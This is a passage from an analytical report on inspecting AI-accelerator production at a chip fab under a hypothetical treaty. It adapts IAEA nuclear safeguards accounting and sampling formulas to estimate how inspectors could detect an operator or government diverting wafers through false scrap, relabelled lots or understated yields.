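| Opening stock | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
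| Starts | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Shipments | 29,400 | 28,400 | 28,400 |
| Scrap | 600 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Closing stock | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

An operator who simply took the wafers would be 1,000 short, and no measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA makes the same distinction in its safeguards glossary. If a plant handles items that inspectors can count, the unexplained amount should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. The IAEA expects a nonzero figure for bulk material such as uranium gas.

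Wafers are discrete items, and each one normally has its own number, which a laser cuts into the surface early in production, so inspectors could check identities as well as totals. They could also count the wafers in a closed box by weighing it.

A fab's accounts become uncertain at the dies, because counting them doesn't show how many work. The IAEA's figures for bulk material suggest that the accounts would be weakest for what the fab rejects. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.2% for an enrichment plant's balance, 4% for a separate store of scrap and 25% for a store of waste.

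### Ways to hide 1,000 wafers

The operator therefore has to either falsify an entry in the balance, or report the true wafer count but lie about what the wafers carry, how many dies work or where the wafers go.

| Method | Who has to take part | Records that would not match |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wafers without logging them | Production planners, the staff who run the fab's software, supervisors on every shift | Blank-wafer deliveries, lithography logs, a count of boxes on the floor |
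| Declaring good wafers as scrap | Process engineers, the waste contractor | Scrap destruction |
| Understating the yield | Test engineers, the firm that cuts up the wafers, probably the chip's designer | Raw test data, the number of rejected dies |
| Declaring accelerators as phone processors | Planners, test engineers, a phone-chip customer | Wafers printed with each mask, test data, the customer's receipts |
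| Declaring accelerators as engineering lots | A few process engineers and their manager | Lithography logs, scrap destruction |
| Sending wafers to an undeclared packaging site | Shipping staff, the owner of the site | Packaging volumes, HBM deliveries |

An operator who started 31,000 wafers a month and logged 30,000 would always have 3,000 unlogged wafers moving through the plant. The blank-wafer suppliers' records would be a weak check. If the fab used another 6,000 blanks a month to test its machines, deliveries would rise from 36,000 to 37,000, or 2.8%, and the operator could attribute the increase to extra testing. The lithography logs would be more useful, because they would show that the accelerator's masks had printed 11,000 wafers a month instead of 10,000.

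A surprise count would be better still. Inspectors would pick boxes from the floor and look for them on the operator's list, instead of picking lots from the list. Of about 3,720 lots in the line, 120 would be missing from the list, so checking 92 boxes at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one unlogged lot. If they counted everything, the balance would show a surplus of 3,000 wafers.

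False scrap is easier both to arrange and to stop. Declaring 1,000 good accelerator wafers as scrap would raise that product's scrap rate from 2% to 12%, which the operator of a mature line would struggle to explain for long. It could plausibly blame an accident for a month or two, since TSMC had to scrap a large number of wafers in 2019 after receiving a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used in printing. Inspectors could insist on watching the fab destroy its scrap. They would need to check each wafer's number and pattern, because a fab has plenty of used test wafers that it could crush instead.

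Declaring the accelerators as phone processors leaves every total in the wafer balance correct. Mask orders would not reveal the diversion either, because this fab already has a legitimate set of masks for the accelerator, whereas a fab with no declared accelerators would have to buy a set. To detect the diversion, inspectors would need to know how many wafers each mask had printed. The accelerator's masks would have printed 1,000 more wafers than declared and the phone processor's 1,000 fewer, unless the operator had moved some of the printing to a linked building.

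The phone processors would also be missing. The 1,000 wafers should have yielded nearly 600,000 of them. A real customer would have to lie about receiving them or have ordered fewer than the fab declared. The operator could invent a customer or use a front company, but inspectors could ask which phones the chips went into.

Diverting wafers through engineering lots requires the fewest accomplices. Fabs run these lots to test new recipes or find the cause of defects. The lots often carry real products, usually have no customer and may be scrapped, so an accelerator wafer in one looks normal. If the fab declared 60 engineering lots a month, hiding 40 false ones among them would be reckless, but hiding four would be easy. The best response is to treat engineering lots as a separate group and inspect them heavily. If four of the 60 were false, opening 32 would give a 95% chance of finding at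 least one.

In the last method, the operator makes the wafers and declares them honestly, then sends 1,000 of them somewhere other than the declared packaging plant. The IAEA checks for this kind of diversion of nuclear material in two ways. It matches each shipment that one site reports with a receipt that another reports, and sends governments the results twice a year. It also compares the amount the shipper declared with the amount the receiver measured. Durst and colleagues explain that the agency considers this difference alongside the unexplained loss at the plant. For chips, inspectors would have to match shipments more often than twice a year, because packaging takes only one or two months.

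The packaging plant could help the fab hide missing dies by reporting them as failures, but only on a small scale. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the Numbers* (2026), TSMC claims a yield above 98% for its largest CoWoS packages. A 2% loss on this invented fab's declared output would be about 7,700 dies a month, so the plant could hide a few thousand at most. A less capable packager could hide more, since a loss of a quarter, like the one reported for Huawei's accelerators, would account for 96,000 dies a month.

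Whichever method the operator chooses, the diverted dies will probably need HBM. At four stacks per die, as in Huawei's 910C, the declared output would use about 1.54 million stacks a month. The 38,400 extra dies would need another 153,600, an increase of 10%. Inspectors should notice a difference that large if they have the memory makers' figures. But the US rule on HBM exports tolerates a 1% discrepancy, which here would be 15,360 stacks a month, enough for the dies from four false lots.

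### Yield as cover

If the operator declares a yield of 55% on the accelerator wafers when the true figure is 60%, it hides 32,000 good dies a month:

10,000 wafers × 64 dies × 5% = 32,000

That is nearly as many dies as it would get by diverting 1,000 wafers, but no wafer is missing. It would have to understate the yield by six percentage points to hide the full 38,400 dies this way.

Published data are too imprecise to reveal a false declaration of this size. Chipmakers rarely disclose the yield of a particular product, but TSMC sometimes discloses defect densities for its processes. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reported that the company's 5nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre during its 2020 production ramp-up. By the textbook formula, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 51% at the lower figure and 48% at the higher one. The range in this one published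 figure therefore changes the estimated yield by almost three percentage points.

| Declared yield, 800 mm² die | Implied defects per cm² | Good dies hidden a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 0.073 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.087 | 32,000 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 64,000 |
| 40% | 0.145 | 128,000 |

A declared yield of 40% would stand out on a mature line, because it implies twice the true defect density and a process worse than 5nm was in 2020. A yield of 50% would match the 2020 figure and might prompt questions. A yield of 55% implies a lower defect density than any in the 2020 report, so an inspector with only published data would have no reason to doubt it.

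Changes in yield over time are a little more informative. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported that the company's 2nm process had fewer defects than its 3nm, 5nm and 7nm processes at the same stage of development, and in 2026 TSMC claimed that 2nm defects were also falling faster than 3nm defects had. Inspectors could compare a declared yield with the path of earlier processes. If the declared yield fell from 60% to 55% in the middle of production, the operator would need to explain the drop. But an operator who understated yield from the first month would produce an ordinary-looking curve that lagged by a few months. Outsiders have very little information about the absolute level of yield. TSMC's annual report for 2025, for example, describes "excellent progress" in 2nm yield.

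Inspectors can also look for clues in the phone processors, which pass through the same machines. At the true defect density, about 93% of the 100 mm² phone dies should work, compared with 92% if the operator's claim were correct. The fab makes so many of these dies that inspectors could easily measure a difference of one percentage point. But they could not be sure what caused it, because each design has its own weaknesses that the formula ignores.

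Suppose that with all this evidence inspectors could estimate the true accelerator yield with a standard deviation of two percentage points, or 12,800 of the 640,000 dies. Under the rule from enrichment accounting, the smallest loss they would reliably detect is 3.3 standard deviations, or about 42,000 dies a month, so the false 55% yield would probably pass. If they could close the balance for good dies to within 0.2%, as the IAEA expects for uranium, they would reliably detect a loss of about 2,500 dies.

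Inspectors could do much better by examining the rejects. An operator who declares a yield of 55% is claiming that 288,000 dies a month failed, when only 256,000 did. If the other 32,000 working dies were still among the rejects, one reject in nine would work, and retesting 26 at random would give a 95% chance of finding a working one. An honest fab also throws away some dies that would pass a second test, so inspectors would need to retest perhaps 100 to 200 and see whether the share that worked was unusually high. If the operator had already removed the working dies, the pile would be 32,000 short.

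For this check, inspectors need to see every reject before anyone discards it, and the rejects are often at another company's packaging plant. Inspectors would also need the test equipment and the designer's test software. The designer would probably be willing to help, since it usually loses out from a false yield too. For example, a designer that pays for whole wafers might receive 35 good dies from each instead of 38.

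### How many lots to open

Inspectors who want to find accelerators under another product's name have to open boxes. Suppose a month's production is N lots and d of them are false. If inspectors examine n lots at random, each false lot escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing the diversion that inspectors are willing to accept, and solving for n gives

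n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start from this formula in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* and describe their approach as consistent with the IAEA's. The formula is an approximation, because opening one box slightly changes the odds for the rest. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation never saves more than three samples in the cases that matter for safeguards.

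The invented fab makes 1,200 lots a month. The table shows how many lots inspectors would have to open to reach each of two levels of confidence. The 50% column matches the standard the IAEA applies to cylinders arriving at enrichment plants, according to Durst and colleagues.

| False lots a month | Good dies diverted | Lots to open for a 50% chance | Lots to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
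| 40 | 38,400 | 21 | 87 |
| 11 | 10,560 | 74 | 287 |
| 4 | 3,840 | 191 | 633 |
| 1 | 960 | 600 | 1,140 |

A small team could open 87 boxes a month, or about three a day. At four false lots a month, it would have to open 21 a day, more than half of what the fab ships. The exact calculation gives 86 and 632 boxes a month, so the approximation is one box too high in each case.

Inspectors can reduce the work by leaving out the 400 lots that the fab declares as accelerators, because a hidden accelerator lot would be declared as something else. Among the remaining 800, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false lot falls to 58 lots if 40 are false and 422 if four are.

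The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a false lot when they open it. This is reasonable for accelerators declared as phone processors, but less so when the declared product is a gaming graphics chip of about the same size. If inspectors recognised only half of the false lots they opened, opening 87 boxes would give them about a 77% chance of catching the operator, and they would need to open 174 to get back to 95%.

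It also treats all lots as equally valuable. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally untrue of nuclear material, and it would be untrue of chips too. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes everything from as few items as possible. In a fab, an operator who waited for the test results could divert the best lots. If those had a 70% yield, the operator would need only 35 lots a month to collect 38,400 dies, and inspectors would have to open 99 boxes instead of 87.

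An intelligent operator would also mix methods. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) worked out the best way to steal one bomb's worth of uranium from an imaginary but realistic enrichment plant in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. The best strategy was to take 59.8 of the 60 kg in a single cylinder of enriched uranium and the rest from the tails. Inspectors who measured 137 of the plant's 1,800 cylinders would have caught this only 11% of the time.

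The operator of the invented fab could similarly relabel 20 lots and understate the yield by three points. That would still give it 38,400 dies, but the chance that inspectors who open 87 boxes would find a false lot falls from 95% to 78%. The operator would also have to understate the yield by only half as much as if it used that method alone. Bevill and colleagues multiply the chances of escaping each check to get the chance of escaping them all, so retests of rejected dies would still add to the operator's risk of being caught. An inspectorate with a fixed number of staff would probably do better to spread them across all these checks than to perfect one.

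### Repeated months and the length of the line

If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching an operator each time it cheats, an operator that cheats every month has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of going undetected for five months. The same multiplication shows how a slow diversion compares with a fast one.

When inspectors open 87 of 1,200 boxes a month, each false lot has a 7.25% chance of being among them. If the operator diverts four lots a month, the chance of detection is 26% after one month, 59% after three and 95% after ten. By then it has diverted 40 lots, as many as it would have diverted in one month at the faster rate. For a given share of boxes opened, the chance of detection depends on the total number of false lots, so spreading them over more months delays detection but does not make it less likely.

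Timing matters a good deal, though, because dies from the early months are already in use. In the table below, the operator starts its first false wafers at the start of month 1, and they leave the line in month 4. Packaging takes another one or two months.

| | 40 false lots a month | 4 false lots a month |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reach a 95% chance of detection | End of month 4 | End of month 13 |
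| Diverted dies that have left the fab | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| Diverted dies still in the line | 115,200 | 11,520 |
| Earliest accelerators in use | None, or only just | For seven months or more |

Because a wafer spends three months in production, inspectors in the faster case would probably catch the operator before it had a working accelerator, and they could stop three-quarters of the dies before they left the line. They could gain roughly another six weeks by opening boxes halfway through production, but they would have fewer finished layers to examine.

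The slower case produces only 3,840 dies a month, although it looks worse. Whether that matters depends on the treaty. The operator would need nearly three months to reach Baker's 10,000 chips and more than two years to reach his upper figure of 100,000. Under MIRI's draft, one lot could be enough for a banned training run, and inspectors would have to open 95% of all boxes to have a 95% chance of catching that lot.

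Repeating the checks each month does less to expose a false yield. Durst and colleagues describe how the IAEA adds up a plant's unexplained losses from one period to the next, because honest errors should partly cancel out while theft accumulates. If the inspectors' two-point error in estimating the yield varied randomly from month to month, averaging a year of figures would reduce it to about 0.6 points, and they could reliably detect a declared yield that was wrong by 1.9 points. But the error would probably be much the same each month, because it comes mainly from not knowing how well this particular design ought to yield, so averaging would not remove it. Retesting rejects does work better with repetition, because each month brings new rejects to test.

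### If the government is helping

The calculations so far assume that the fab is cheating alone. Scher and Thiergart expect the cheats to be well-resourced governments, which could interfere with nearly every check.

A private operator has to persuade its waste contractor, packaging plant and customers to falsify their records, and any of them might refuse. A government can order companies on its own territory to do it. Inspectors could then rely only on records held abroad, so the value of each comparison would depend on where the suppliers are. For a fab in Taiwan, HBM deliveries would be strong evidence, because the main memory makers are Korean and American. They would be weaker evidence for Samsung's fabs in South Korea, because Samsung makes both logic dies and HBM and also packages chips. A country that made its own blanks, masks, memory and packages could keep a complete and consistent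 set of false accounts.

Opening boxes at random would still work as long as the inspectors' choices stayed secret, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. A government could listen to the inspectors' calls, delay them at the gate or warn the fab that they were coming. If the fab learned in time which boxes they had picked, it could swap the contents, and opening 87 would achieve nothing. Inspectors would have to choose boxes on the spot, keep them in sight and check the number on each wafer.

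Employees might report the fraud, since each method needs several people to take part, most of them for months. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and could be used to check claims about chip production. If a government were involved, more people would know about the fraud, but anyone who reported it would be accusing their own government and would need protection abroad.

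The government could also leave the licensed fab alone and make the chips at an undeclared one. Inspectors would then open their boxes every month and find nothing wrong. Early nuclear inspections failed in this way, as in Iraq, although Baker found that every weapons programme they missed came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. An AI programme might move faster.

Finally, a government could expel the inspectors and divert the line openly. The hypothetical fab's line always contains about 30,000 wafers of legal accelerators, enough for 1.15 million good dies, or more than ten times Baker's upper figure. The government could finish those wafers over the next three months and keep them all, but it would need about 4.6 million stacks of HBM to use them. If the country imported its memory, limiting its stock to a few weeks' supply would probably reduce the damage more than any number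 of inspections at the fab.
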